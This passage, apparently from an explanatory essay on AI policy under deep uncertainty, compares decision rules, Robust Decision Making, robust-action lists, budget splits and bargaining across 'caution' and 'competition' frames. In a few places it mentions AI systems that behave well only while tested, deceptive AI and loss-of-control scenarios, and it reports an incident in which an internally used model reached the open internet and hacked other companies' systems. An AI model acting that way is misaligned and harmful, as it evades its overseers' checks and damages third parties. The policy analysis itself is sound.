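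The quota protects against a problem called weak optimism. Each month without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident, so it keeps going even though the regulator would stop if it had the same information. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research doesn't reliably prevent this, and the losses to society can be unlimited.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds a second way of learning. People learn about a technology by scaling it up, which is risky because they can't undo it, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. The best worst-case policy is now an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can advance in each period that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Because a developer in the model stands to gain more or lose less than society does, if it wants to go slower than the limit, slowing down is good for society too,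 and the regulator doesn't have to know the developer's reasons.

Under their conditions, it is also the only worst-case policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

This supports the form of a pacing policy, but not any particular speed. In both models, the regulator starts with an agreed probability that the technology is beneficial, and takes the worst case only over what the developer learns and, in some versions, what the developer wants. Someone who can't say whether *p* is 0.2 or 0.6 still can't calculate the limit. Neither model includes a foreign rival, so they also can't settle the main dispute between the caution and competition frames.

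Gan applies worst-case reasoning to a different unknown, the productivity of safety research. A promise has to hold at every productivity the regulator can't rule out. If the regulator plans for the lowest productivity at which Gan's main policy works, customers lose 13% of the value of their AI services. If research is as productive as Gan's main estimate, they lose 4.1% under a policy that starts with 7.5 months of safety work. The difference is roughly what better evidence would be worth to customers.

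*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models AI regulation without using a worst-case rule. Developers and the regulator can hold different beliefs about the risks, and a tax on expected harm fails because the regulator can't observe what a developer believes. The paper recommends that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a trial and use its results to approve or withdraw the system. This works better for harms that show up in trials than for harms from a system that behaves well only while people are testing it.

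### Which rule suits which state of knowledge

If a government has decent evidence for a range of probabilities and the whole range lies between two thresholds, it should use expected value, since more elaborate rules would add nothing.

If the range crosses a threshold, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is a good starting point, because it relies only on what the government knows. The smooth rule is better when some estimates clearly deserve more trust than others. The government should decide on related programmes together, so that it doesn't reject a pair that would have guaranteed a gain.

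When nobody can defend even a range of probabilities, minimax regret seems the most useful rule, provided that the government agrees on its benchmarks in advance and can compare gains and losses across situations. If it can only rank the outcomes, maximin is almost the only rule left. Maximin is most persuasive under Rawls's conditions.

Hurwicz's rule is more useful as a check than as a way to decide. In the example, an official who wants to race has to defend an optimism coefficient above 0.60 to colleagues. Acting on the likeliest frame makes sense only when one frame is nearly certain and preparing for the others would take a lot of resources.

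A government can also try several rules and see whether they lead to the same choice. In the example, it would pace under minimax regret, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, and Hurwicz's rule at medium optimism. The choice is the same partly because the invented scores make pacing a good compromise. If Pace scored 10 instead of 30 when alignment is hard, the government would still pace under minimax regret but would halt under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with the range 0.3 to 0.6.

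When rules disagree like this, an official who has already seen the results can pick whichever rule gives the answer they prefer, so it is safer to choose the rule before filling in the scores. Many analysts of deep uncertainty would instead look for a policy that does well enough in every plausible situation, even if it is best in none.

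## Finding actions that work under every frame

The best-known way to look for such a policy is Robust Decision Making (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed around the turn of the millennium. Instead of starting with a prediction, analysts start with a plan, often one that an agency already has, and search for the futures in which it fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis backward. It has four steps:

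1. The people involved in the decision list their goals, their options and the uncertainties that could affect the result.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time, and record how the plan performs.
3. They search the results for the conditions that distinguish failures from successes.
4. They compare ways of fixing the plan's weaknesses and what each fix would cost.

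The group then redesigns the plan and tests it again until it performs acceptably across a wide range of futures. Members don't have to agree beforehand on which future is most likely.

### A water plan and an insurance programme

In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California, wrote a 25-year plan. The agency intended to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%. It had not considered climate change. Two years later, RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 cases. Each case combined different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, water-saving technology and how much of the plan the agency would carry out. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate.

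The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. Of the six uncertainties RAND examined, only three explained the failures, and only in combination. Precipitation had to fall by at least 10%, the amount seeping into the region's aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected.

RAND then tested an adaptive version of the plan. The agency would make the same investments at first, but every five years it would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap had grown too large. This reduced the failures to about 30. Adding every improvement on RAND's list would have eliminated almost all the failures, but that plan would have been much harder to carry out. The agency chose an adaptive plan with extra recycling and more storage of surplus water, which failed in 25 cases.

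Nobody had estimated how likely each case was, so these counts can't be read as probabilities, such as a 60% chance that the original plan would fail. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis also won over local ratepayers who doubted climate change. That is encouraging, but they developed the method, so they aren't neutral judges of it.

Another RAND study dealt with uncertainty about how a government would behave, which is closer to the uncertainties in AI policy. In 2007, Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND tried every level of compensation from 0 to 100%, along with a range of values for 16 other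 quantities, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money under most plausible assumptions.

Planners in the AI debate could treat a rival government the same way. They could test a policy against every possible Chinese response to an American slowdown, from ignoring it to matching it, instead of assuming one.

### How far analysts have used RDM for AI

Nobody appears to have published a complete RDM analysis of AI strategy. Mengesha (2026) recommends the method in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* but doesn't apply it. He argues that AI companies' safety policies control each company's own releases fairly well but leave everyone unprepared to respond together when prevention fails. He proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses to specified scenarios.

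An earlier proposal, *Rebooting AI Governance*, would simulate governments, companies and users as interacting agents and test policies on tens of thousands of scenarios. It sketches two such models, one about fairness and one about existential risk, but doesn't build either.

RAND has studied AGI through tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision makers in a crisis. Girven reports 52 runs across nine scenarios, and *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes exercises about a robot insurgency. Officials can learn from such exercises which powers or plans they lack. But 52 two-hour sessions can't replace thousands of model runs for finding the combination of conditions that makes a policy fail.

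The closest attempt so far is a pilot study by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They collected scenarios for four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber threats. To limit their bias, they varied three features within each kind, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They also listed 65 capabilities a government might need and rated 13 of them against the scenarios.

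The researchers assigned these ratings themselves, without a simulation. They called a capability "no-regret" in a scenario if it would help without causing serious side effects. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. If a larger study confirms this, a government could start on both before its officials agree about probabilities or how much risk to accept.

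That condition may well not hold, because each capability received at most two ratings. The ranking also depends on which scenarios the team chose. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American emergency-planning exercise from the 2000s were about terrorism, and that the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed toward terrorism.

A full analysis would also need a model that connects policies to outcomes. The water agency had one for rainfall, aquifers and costs. For AI, nobody has a comparable model of how much a slowdown would reduce the chance of catastrophe. RDM doesn't need accurate predictions, because analysts use the model only to work out what follows from each set of assumptions. But the model has to include the mechanisms that matter. Rerunning the Channel Tunnel forecasts many times would not have added the low-cost airlines they left out. Analysts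 could start with Gan's calculation for a single AI developer and rerun it with different values for the productivity of safety research. They would have to add rivals that respond, because Gan represents rivals only as a limit on how long the developer may delay.

### Robust satisficing

To choose among the options they have tested, RDM analysts tend to favour *robust satisficing*, which means picking the option that does well enough in as many futures as possible. In the invented four-column example, the situations are that only alignment is hard, only a rival's lead is dangerous, both are true, or neither is. Race scores 0, 100, 0 and 90 in them, Pace 30, 80, 25 and 85, and Halt 50, 40, 10 and 60. The government's choice depends on what it considers good enough:

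| Satisfactory score | Race | Pace | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Pace |
| 40 or more | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Halt |
| 90 or more | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Race |

As with the choice of rule, the government should set the standard before anyone sees the scores.

Mogensen and Thorstad, who are philosophers, first ask whether the rule works in practice, and find too little evidence to say. RDM is young, and the policies it informs take decades to show results. The frequent failures of prediction-based planning don't show that robust satisficing is better than other alternatives. The case for the rule therefore has to come from argument.

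The argument for robust satisficing that Mogensen and Thorstad find most appealing is that a policy can be optimal under a planner's best-guess probabilities and disastrous under others that the evidence also allows. It is therefore safer to choose a policy that does acceptably under most of them. Starr's domain criterion has a similar aim, but it counts only the probabilities under which each option is best. Mogensen and Thorstad treat each set of probabilities as a voter. They compare the domain criterion to plurality voting, where each voter picks one favourite, and robust satisficing to approval voting, where each voter can back every acceptable option.

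The two rules can disagree. In the two-column example, the domain criterion favours racing if *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that any expected score of at least 50 is acceptable. Race meets that standard for half the values of *p* and Pace for 60%, so the second rule favours pacing.

An advantage of approval voting is that similar options don't split the vote. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine that 60% of voters prefer a combined carbon tax and subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If there are two versions of the combined policy on offer, its supporters may divide evenly between them, so the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most of those supporters would approve both versions.

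This works only if the standard stays fixed. RDM analysts often define "well enough" as low regret, but an option's regret can change when someone adds another option, which is how the unrealistic treaty changed the minimax-regret choice. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute standard, especially for catastrophes. When no policy could have prevented a disaster, every policy has zero regret, however bad the disaster is.

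Their most serious worry is that robust satisficing may depend on the probabilities it is supposed to avoid. To claim that a policy works in more futures than another, a planner has to count futures, and counting each one once is hard to distinguish from treating them as equally likely. In the four-column example, each policy meets a standard of 50 in two situations. Splitting "only alignment is hard" into two versions would make Halt the winner without any new evidence.

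Someone who counts probabilities instead of futures could answer that if the evidence doesn't support any single probability, none of the candidates is the true one, so a count of them is not a probability of anything. This answer fails for RDM analysts, who normally count futures, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm verdict. They think approval voting improves on plurality voting here, but some other voting method that needs no standard might be better still.

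The objection weakens the final count much more than the search for failures. The water agency would have learned which three conditions threatened its plan even if RAND had sampled the cases differently. So a government can use RDM to find out when each policy fails and redesign that policy, while treating any count of successes as a rough guide.

### Three lists of robust actions

Without a model to run, several writers have listed actions by judgement. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky names four that he thinks are valuable whichever frame is right: technical alignment research, research on the open strategic questions, work to give governments and societies better values, and efforts to spread ideas and build communities of people who take the stakes seriously. On the third, he reasons that helping a particular country get ahead in AI could turn out well or badly, but that more thoughtful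 and inclusive leaders would be good in any country that might get ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, want policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They sort measures for making society more resilient into four groups and call the first three "no regret":

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
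- building capacity, through research on AI risks, transparency requirements, technical expertise in government and international cooperation
- direct preparation, such as early-warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers

Their fourth group of measures includes promoting competition, releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one. Whether these measures help depends on the frame, because they could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

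The newest list responds to a letter from July 2026, in which over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop the tools to pace automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank known as IFP, isn't sure that such research will cause a dangerous acceleration, but it thinks the government should prepare. It sets five criteria for near-term policies:

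- They should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared acceleration never happens.
- They should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- They should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

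IFP then proposes 23 measures, including at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Action | Karnofsky | Narayanan and Kapoor | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research to make AI safer | For | For | For |
| Disclosure by AI companies | Not listed | For | For |
| Controls on chip exports | Not listed | Against | For |
| Open release of models | Not listed | For, cautiously | Not listed |

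The lists overlap most on research and information, but they conflict on chip exports. IFP wants stricter controls to extend the American lead, which would give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor reject export controls and other attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think the knowledge is already too widespread for such limits to work, and that the attempt would concentrate power. So planners can sincerely call an action robust when people in another frame consider it harmful.

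Spreading ideas, one of the actions on Karnofsky's own list, has a similar problem. He later warned that messages about AI's power can push governments to race, so spreading ideas is robust only if the audience also takes in the danger.

### Testing for hidden dependence on a frame

RDM grew partly out of assumption-based planning, in which planners look for "load-bearing" assumptions, the ones whose failure would make the whole plan fail. Planners can test any item on these lists in a similar way, by asking under each frame what would have to be true for the action to do harm, particularly by speeding up development or helping a rival. If they find a plausible answer, they try to redesign the action.

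**Alignment research** looks like the safest choice. People in the caution frame want it, and people in the competition frame can use it, since a country gains little from winning a race with a system it can't direct. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see deceptive AI as an engineering problem, want research on designs less prone to pursuing the wrong goal.

The first example in Karnofsky's list was training AI systems on human feedback so that their summaries would match what people want. OpenAI later used similar training to build ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into the field. Nobody knows how much later such products would have appeared without this training, or how much safer it made them. Still, research that makes AI follow instructions also makes it easier to sell. In Carlsmith's terms, the work reduces danger only if it extends a developer's safety range more than it advances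 the capability frontier.

Success can also speed up development. IFP suggests that companies might move resources from the riskiest automated research to safety problems whose solutions "would allow automated AI research to continue". This benefits everyone if the solutions are sound, but solutions that only look sound remove the reason for going slowly. Published methods can also help rivals, including authoritarian governments that want more obedient systems.

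A funder could reduce these risks by favouring work with less commercial value, such as ways to detect deception or to show that a system is unsafe. People who hold the competition frame might want to keep a few results secret, and people who hold the caution frame could object because they want every developer to have them. Alignment research as a broad category therefore works under every frame, though some individual projects don't.

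**Transparency rules** sound even less controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor call transparency unconditionally helpful, but that depends on what companies have to disclose. Accident reports would help under every frame. A description of how a company trained its best model might help its competitors. Releasing the model can also reveal a good deal, even without a description, as happened with OpenAI's o1.

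IFP deals with this by separating mandatory disclosure from voluntary disclosure. It would have Congress require companies to disclose how they manage risk, what incidents occur, and how they intend their models to behave. It wants companies to publish much more than that voluntarily, including how capabilities grow as they scale up training. It argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of this already, and it makes an exception for recent breakthroughs.

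The exception may have to be fairly large, because Chinese developers rely partly on copying American methods. Outsiders most need to understand the newest methods, which are also the ones rivals are least likely to have. A public report that AI now does most of a company's research could also alarm a foreign government into hurrying, even without technical details. Confidential reports to the government are safer for sensitive facts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require such reports about the risks of models that companies use internally.

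Transparency is too broad a category to assess for robustness as a whole. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection pass the test in all three frames, with small costs for companies. Mandatory publication of training methods fails in the competition frame, and also in the caution frame if it helps more companies reach the frontier.

### What robust actions leave undecided

Redesigning an action until nobody objects can remove whatever made it effective. California and New York have passed laws that require some transparency from the most advanced AI developers. According to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which a model it was using internally reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

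The crisis-planning pilot shows the same trade-off. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis, mobilising institutions fell from near the top of the ranking to 4% of scenarios, and containing AI systems in deployment came first at 32%. Containment is needed in fewer crises than coordination, but it can settle the outcome, which coordination seldom does. The most severe crises may also need many capabilities at once. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government that had prepared only the most widely useful ones might have achieved very little. These figures come from the same few ratings, but the pattern is plausible, because a rule that counts how often something helps will tend to undervalue protection against a rare disaster.

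IFP's criteria have a related gap. The third covers whether a policy is cheap or useful if the danger turns out to be small, but none of the five covers whether the policies would be enough if it turned out to be large.

Robust actions also don't settle how fast to develop AI. Suppose the invented government funds an alignment programme that adds 10 points to every policy's score if alignment is hard, so Race scores 10, Pace 40 and Halt 60. The programme is worth having, but it doesn't change the differences between the policies' scores, so the thresholds stay at 0.40 and 0.67.

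The result changes if the research helps only developers who go slowly enough to use it. If it adds 20 points to Pace and Halt but nothing to Race, the first threshold falls to 0.29. This strengthens the case for pacing, but a government that can only place *p* between 0.2 and 0.6 still can't tell whether to race.

While a government postpones the choice, funding research and collecting reports, companies keep developing AI at whatever speed they prefer. IFP proposes guidelines with risk thresholds, and suggests moving resources away from dangerous research once a company crosses one. It doesn't claim that any company has done so. People who disagree only about how quickly AI will advance could accept the same thresholds, but those who disagree about how much danger is acceptable would want them in different places.

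Some robust actions do make the later choice easier, because they add options. IFP wants the government to develop ways to verify what AI developers in other countries are doing with their computing power. In the invented table, Halt scores only 10 when both dangers are real, because the rival carries on. With reliable verification, the government could offer a halt that applied to both sides and find out if the rival cheated. This would give people in the caution frame a better chance of a slowdown and people in the competition frame more information about a rival. Verification takes years to develop, so it can only help if the work begins before anyone has decided whether to use it.

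Even actions that pass these tests may be underfunded. Mengesha explains that preparation benefits nearly everyone a little, while the costs fall on the companies that have to slow down, limit their products or pay for emergency capacity they may never use. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

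## Dividing a budget or a vote among frames

A government that pays for such preparation itself still has to decide how much money each frame's projects get. A sensible split depends on how much good extra money does in each project and on whether the projects work against each other. Believing there is a 60% chance that alignment is hard is therefore not enough to justify spending 60% of the budget on alignment research.

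### When a credence should become a share

Suppose a foundation can fund alignment research, which helps only if alignment is hard, and domestic chip factories, which help only if a rival's lead is dangerous. Exactly one of these situations is real, and the foundation's credence in the first is 0.6. Call alignment research's share of the budget *s*, and let *f* be the good that a given share does:

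Expected benefit = 0.6 × *f*(*s*) + 0.4 × *f*(1 − *s*)

If every dollar does as much good as the one before, *f*(*s*) is *s*, and the expected benefit is 0.4 + 0.2*s*. This is highest when *s* is 1, so alignment research should get the whole budget. A 60:40 split would achieve 0.52 instead of 0.60.

With diminishing returns, the foundation should move money between the programmes until an extra dollar has the same expected benefit in each. If the benefit grows with the square root of spending, four times the money does twice as much good, and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/√*s*. The best split then satisfies:

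0.6 / √*s* = 0.4 / √(1 − *s*)

Squaring both sides gives 0.36 / *s* = 0.16 / (1 − *s*), so *s* is 0.36 / 0.52, or about 69%.

If the benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good, and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/*s*, where *s* is the frame's share of the budget. For two frames with credences of 60% and 40%, the expected value of an extra dollar is equal when 0.6 / *s* = 0.4 / (1 − *s*), so the first frame's share is 60%. The same algebra works for any credence, so each frame's share should equal its credence when returns are logarithmic. If returns diminish faster, the best split is closer to half and half.

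These results assume that the stakes are equal in both situations and that nobody else is spending money. If the stakes differ, the foundation multiplies each credence by how much success would matter. With logarithmic returns, a foundation whose credence in hard alignment is only 0.2 should give it half the budget if success there matters four times as much, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1.

Other people's spending can matter just as much. Suppose the foundation has $100 million, its credence in hard alignment is again 0.6, and investors have already put $50 million into chip factories. The foundation should aim for a 60:40 split of the combined $150 million by giving $90 million to alignment research and $10 million to factories.

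### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy faced a larger version of this problem, because it was choosing among helping the global poor, helping farm animals and preventing global catastrophes. Its answer, explained in Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016), was to put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible. Karnofsky did not call for equal shares and had no formula for setting their size.

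Karnofsky first gives the case against diversifying. By his rough figures, campaigns to free hens from cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a person's, and no good if hens don't matter morally. When giving would do that much more good under one worldview than under the others, even a 1% chance that this worldview is right can outweigh them. A funder that only wants to do as much good as possible on average would then spend its whole budget according to that worldview.

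He thinks diversification makes sense when a funder finds several worldviews highly plausible and would get strongly diminishing returns from backing only one. For causes such as AI risk, he guessed that once a funder is giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose one of ten worldviews looks five times as good as each of the others. Spending the whole budget on the best one achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while spreading it evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14. If returns diminished at this rate at every scale, the foundation with a credence of 0.6 would give alignment research about 64% of its budget.

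Karnofsky's second reason doesn't require a common measure of good. He imagines people with different values agreeing on rules before they know which of them will be rich. They would probably agree that anyone who ends up with far more than the rest should give some of it to everyone's most important causes. He guesses that the rich person could keep a tenth of the money for their own cause and still do half as much good there as with all of it, while the others would gain a great deal.

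Diversifying also keeps options open, since a funder with staff in several fields can expand quickly in one of them if it changes its mind. Karnofsky didn't recommend diversifying to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. Donations of that size would hardly affect the returns to a cause.

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that fixed budgets for each worldview imply inconsistent values and miss improvements that would help one worldview without hurting another. In an invented example, a funder has separate budgets for caution and competition. An extra $1 million for caution buys one unit of safety this year but only half a unit next year, while an extra $1 million for competition buys one unit of lead in either year. If the competition team lends the caution team $1 million this year and is repaid next year, the funder gains half a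 unit of safety and loses no lead.

Sempere accepts that trades between budgets could fix this, but considers them a hack and suspects a deeper problem with the approach. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification*, a newer explanation from the renamed funder, says that moral frameworks may have no common scale. The funder therefore allocates money mostly by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of inconsistent values, but it doesn't justify refusing the loan, because the caution team gains by its own standard and the competition team loses nothing.

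### When programmes cancel out

A funder can support both hen welfare campaigns and malaria nets without either undoing the other, but if it funds both speeding up AI and slowing it down, the two efforts can cancel out.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) generally like matching shares to credences, but describe a case in which it wastes the whole budget. A donor has equal credence in a theory that favours creating happy people and one on which creating anyone is wrong. She gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, which leaves the population as it was. Both theories rank malaria nets above this split, although neither ranks them first.

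Their numbers fit AI policy quite well. Suppose supporters of racing give +10 to spending the whole budget on faster development and −10 to spending it on a slowdown, and supporters of a slowdown give the opposite scores. Both groups give +3 to spending it on ways to verify what foreign AI developers are doing. An even split between faster development and a slowdown scores 0 for both groups. A 60:40 split in favour of faster development scores +2 for supporters of racing and −2 for supporters of a slowdown, so both would still prefer verification.

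Maximising expected value leads to the same choice here, if the two groups' scores are comparable. With a credence of 0.6 that the supporters of racing are right, spending everything on speed has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, compared with 3 for verification. Speed would be the better choice only at a credence above 0.65. Splitting the budget by credence fails because the earlier formula adds up the programmes' benefits as if they were independent.

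Most programmes interfere with each other only partly. Building chip factories doesn't make alignment research useless, but it may leave less time to use the results. Some projects also need to reach a certain size before they work. A verification system that covers half of a rival's data centres might be worth very little, because the rival could use the other half.

A funder can reduce these conflicts through the projects it chooses. Maas, who favours a portfolio, writes in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* that he leans towards work that provides information, supports many other strategies or keeps options open, and that he is warier of far-reaching steps that are hard to reverse.

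### Giving each frame a vote

Some decisions can't be split like a budget. A regulator either allows a company to train a model or doesn't. Each frame can still influence such a decision if someone represents it.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop Bostrom's idea for people who don't know which moral theory is right. Such a person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to their credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and then choose. Newberry and Ord suggest a voting rule under which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Because even a small group might win, the majority has a reason to offer it a compromise.

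In Newberry and Ord's example, a diner has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of the 100 delegates care only about human welfare and want the pie, which the diner would enjoy most. The rest oppose pork, and ten of them also object strongly to eating clams. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, which few delegates would choose first but none strongly opposes.

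Suppose the invented government gives the caution frame and the competition frame one delegate each. The caution delegate uses the "alignment is hard" scores (Race 0, Pace 30, Halt 50), and the competition delegate uses the "rival's lead" scores (Race 100, Pace 80, Halt 40). If both vote for their favourites, a coin toss decides between Halt and Race, which gives the caution delegate an average score of 25 and the competition delegate 70. Pace would give them 30 and 80, so they agree on it.

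Even if caution and competition had unequal numbers of delegates, both sides would prefer Pace to the lottery as long as caution had between a third and 60% of the votes. Outside that range, the larger side would prefer the lottery.

Leaving AI policy to a lottery would alarm most people. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate as if there will be a lottery, but the option with the most votes then wins. This works in an imaginary parliament because its members don't have to know the actual rule, which real ministers would soon notice.

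A parliament's majority preferences can also be circular. Suppose three delegates have one vote each. The first prefers Race to Pace and Pace to Halt. The second prefers Pace to Halt and Halt to Race. The third prefers Halt to Race and Race to Pace, perhaps because a half-hearted slowdown would give up the lead without making anyone safer. A majority then prefers Race to Pace, Pace to Halt, and Halt to Race. If the government compares two policies at a time, its choice depends on which two it compares last.

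### Bargaining and the fallback

Delegates may find several deals that all beat the lottery, and then they need a way to choose among them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a fallback, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. The delegates rule out any option that leaves either side below its fallback, then choose the one with the highest Nash product:

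Nash product = (caution's gain)ᵃ × (competition's gain)ᵇ

Each gain is the option's score minus that side's fallback score, and *a* and *b* are the credences in the two frames. If the credences are equal, the government can simply multiply the gains.

Suppose that if the two sides fail to agree, each gets its own worst score, which is 0 for caution and 40 for competition. Relative to those scores, Race gives caution a gain of 0 and competition a gain of 60, while Halt gives them gains of 50 and 0, so the product of the gains is zero under either option. Pace gives them gains of 30 and 40, for a product of 1,200, so the bargain is Pace.

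But in practice, AI companies might keep racing if the talks fail. That fallback gives the caution delegate 0 points and the competition delegate 100. Moving to Pace would raise the caution delegate's score by 30 points and lower the competition delegate's by 20. The competition delegate therefore has no reason to agree, and racing continues.

| If the talks fail | Fallback for caution | Fallback for competition | What each side gains from Pace | Result |
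|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side gets its worst score | 0 | 40 | 30 and 40 | Pace |
| A coin toss decides between Halt and Race | 25 | 70 | 5 and 10 | Pace |
| Racing continues | 0 | 100 | 30 and −20 | Race |
| An existing halt continues | 50 | 40 | −20 and 40 | Halt |

The delegates' scores for the policies are the same in every row, so the fallback alone determines the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that when one person bargains with themselves, there is no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement. They consider several fallbacks and find none clearly right.

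A real coalition does have a fallback, which is whatever happens if it passes no law. People in the caution frame therefore have a reason to change the fallback before they negotiate. If developers needed a regulator's permission for every large training run, a failure to agree could mean a halt, and the competition side would have to offer concessions whether or not alignment is hard.

If each side's fallback is its worst score, adding an option that nobody wants can also change the fallback. Suppose someone proposes a policy that scores 0 for both sides. Competition's worst score falls from 40 to 0, and the Nash product for Halt rises from 0 to 2,000, close to Pace's 2,400. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by ignoring options that are worse for everyone when setting the fallback.

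### Trading across decisions

Even when racing is the fallback, the two sides may reach a deal if they can trade something else. Suppose the government must also decide whether to speed up permits for data centres. Faster permits would add 25 points to the competition delegate's score and subtract 10 from the caution delegate's. The caution delegate would reject faster permits alone, and the competition delegate would reject pacing alone. Together, the two policies give the caution delegate 20 points instead of 0 and the competition delegate 105 instead of 100, so both accept.

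This possibility is also a weakness of bargaining, because the result depends on which decisions the delegates consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. They think any group smaller than all the decisions someone will ever make is arbitrary, and nobody can work through all of those. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that people should group the decisions they can make at the same time. A cabinet could decide on permits and training limits together, but it couldn't settle the next 20 years of AI policy in one meeting. This advice is sensible, but a minister who controls the agenda could still exclude a useful trade.

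### What bargaining gets right and wrong

An advantage of the Nash formula is that the two sides don't need a common scale. If the caution delegate multiplied all their scores by 1,000 because human extinction was at stake, every Nash product would rise by the same factor and the choice wouldn't change. Under expected value, a frame with a tiny credence can dominate a decision if its claimed stakes are enormous, which many people find fanatical. The Nash formula also gives the same result if someone splits the competition frame into two identical frames, as long as the two share the original weight.

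But sometimes high stakes should matter. In her slides for *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is fine and slightly preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. Maximizing expected value would probably mean not eating it. With a lottery as the fallback, the Nash formula gives a 90% chance of eating meat, because no compromise is available and the formula doesn't account for how much more is at stake on one side.

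Bargaining also explains why people like to split budgets less well than it first appears to. When returns don't diminish, the Nash formula can recommend a 60:40 split, but it ranks that split equal to a lottery with a 60% chance of giving everything to the first side and a 40% chance of giving everything to the second. People who want to split a budget would rarely be happy with that lottery. Greaves adds that they want to hedge just as much when the uncertainty is about facts, where diminishing returns already give them a reason to.

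In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of expected value that rescales the theories' scores so that the scores can be compared. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they left the question open.

### Bargaining over values and facts

These philosophers were all writing about moral uncertainty, whereas people in the caution and competition frames disagree about many facts. A compromise between two sides would not settle whether a bridge can carry a lorry. Newberry and Ord themselves describe expected utility as the largely unchallenged approach to factual uncertainty, which overstates the agreement when nobody knows the probabilities. Even then, evidence should count for more than votes.

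In the invented example, the two delegates represent factual claims. If each claim has one delegate and the fallback is a coin toss, the government chooses pacing whether the probability of hard alignment is 0.5 or 0.9. At 0.9, halting has an expected score of 49 and pacing 35, so the bargain loses 14 points. The government could give the caution frame 90% of the votes, but if it trusts that probability enough to set the votes by it, it can calculate expected value directly.

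Real frames mix facts with values, and Karnofsky warns that the two can be very hard to separate. But people can often separate them well enough to agree on some facts first and then bargain over the rest.

Suppose two officials agree there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. The first cares most about losing control of AI, so she triples the scores for the case where alignment is hard. The second cares most about a foreign dictatorship and triples the scores for the case where a rival is dangerous. The first official's expected score for Race is 3 × 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.

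| Policy | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 50 | 150 |
| Pace | 85 | 135 |
| Halt | 95 | 85 |

She wants to halt and he wants to race, but both prefer Pace to a coin toss between the two, which is worth 72.5 to her and 117.5 to him. Bargaining suits this disagreement because they differ only in their values.

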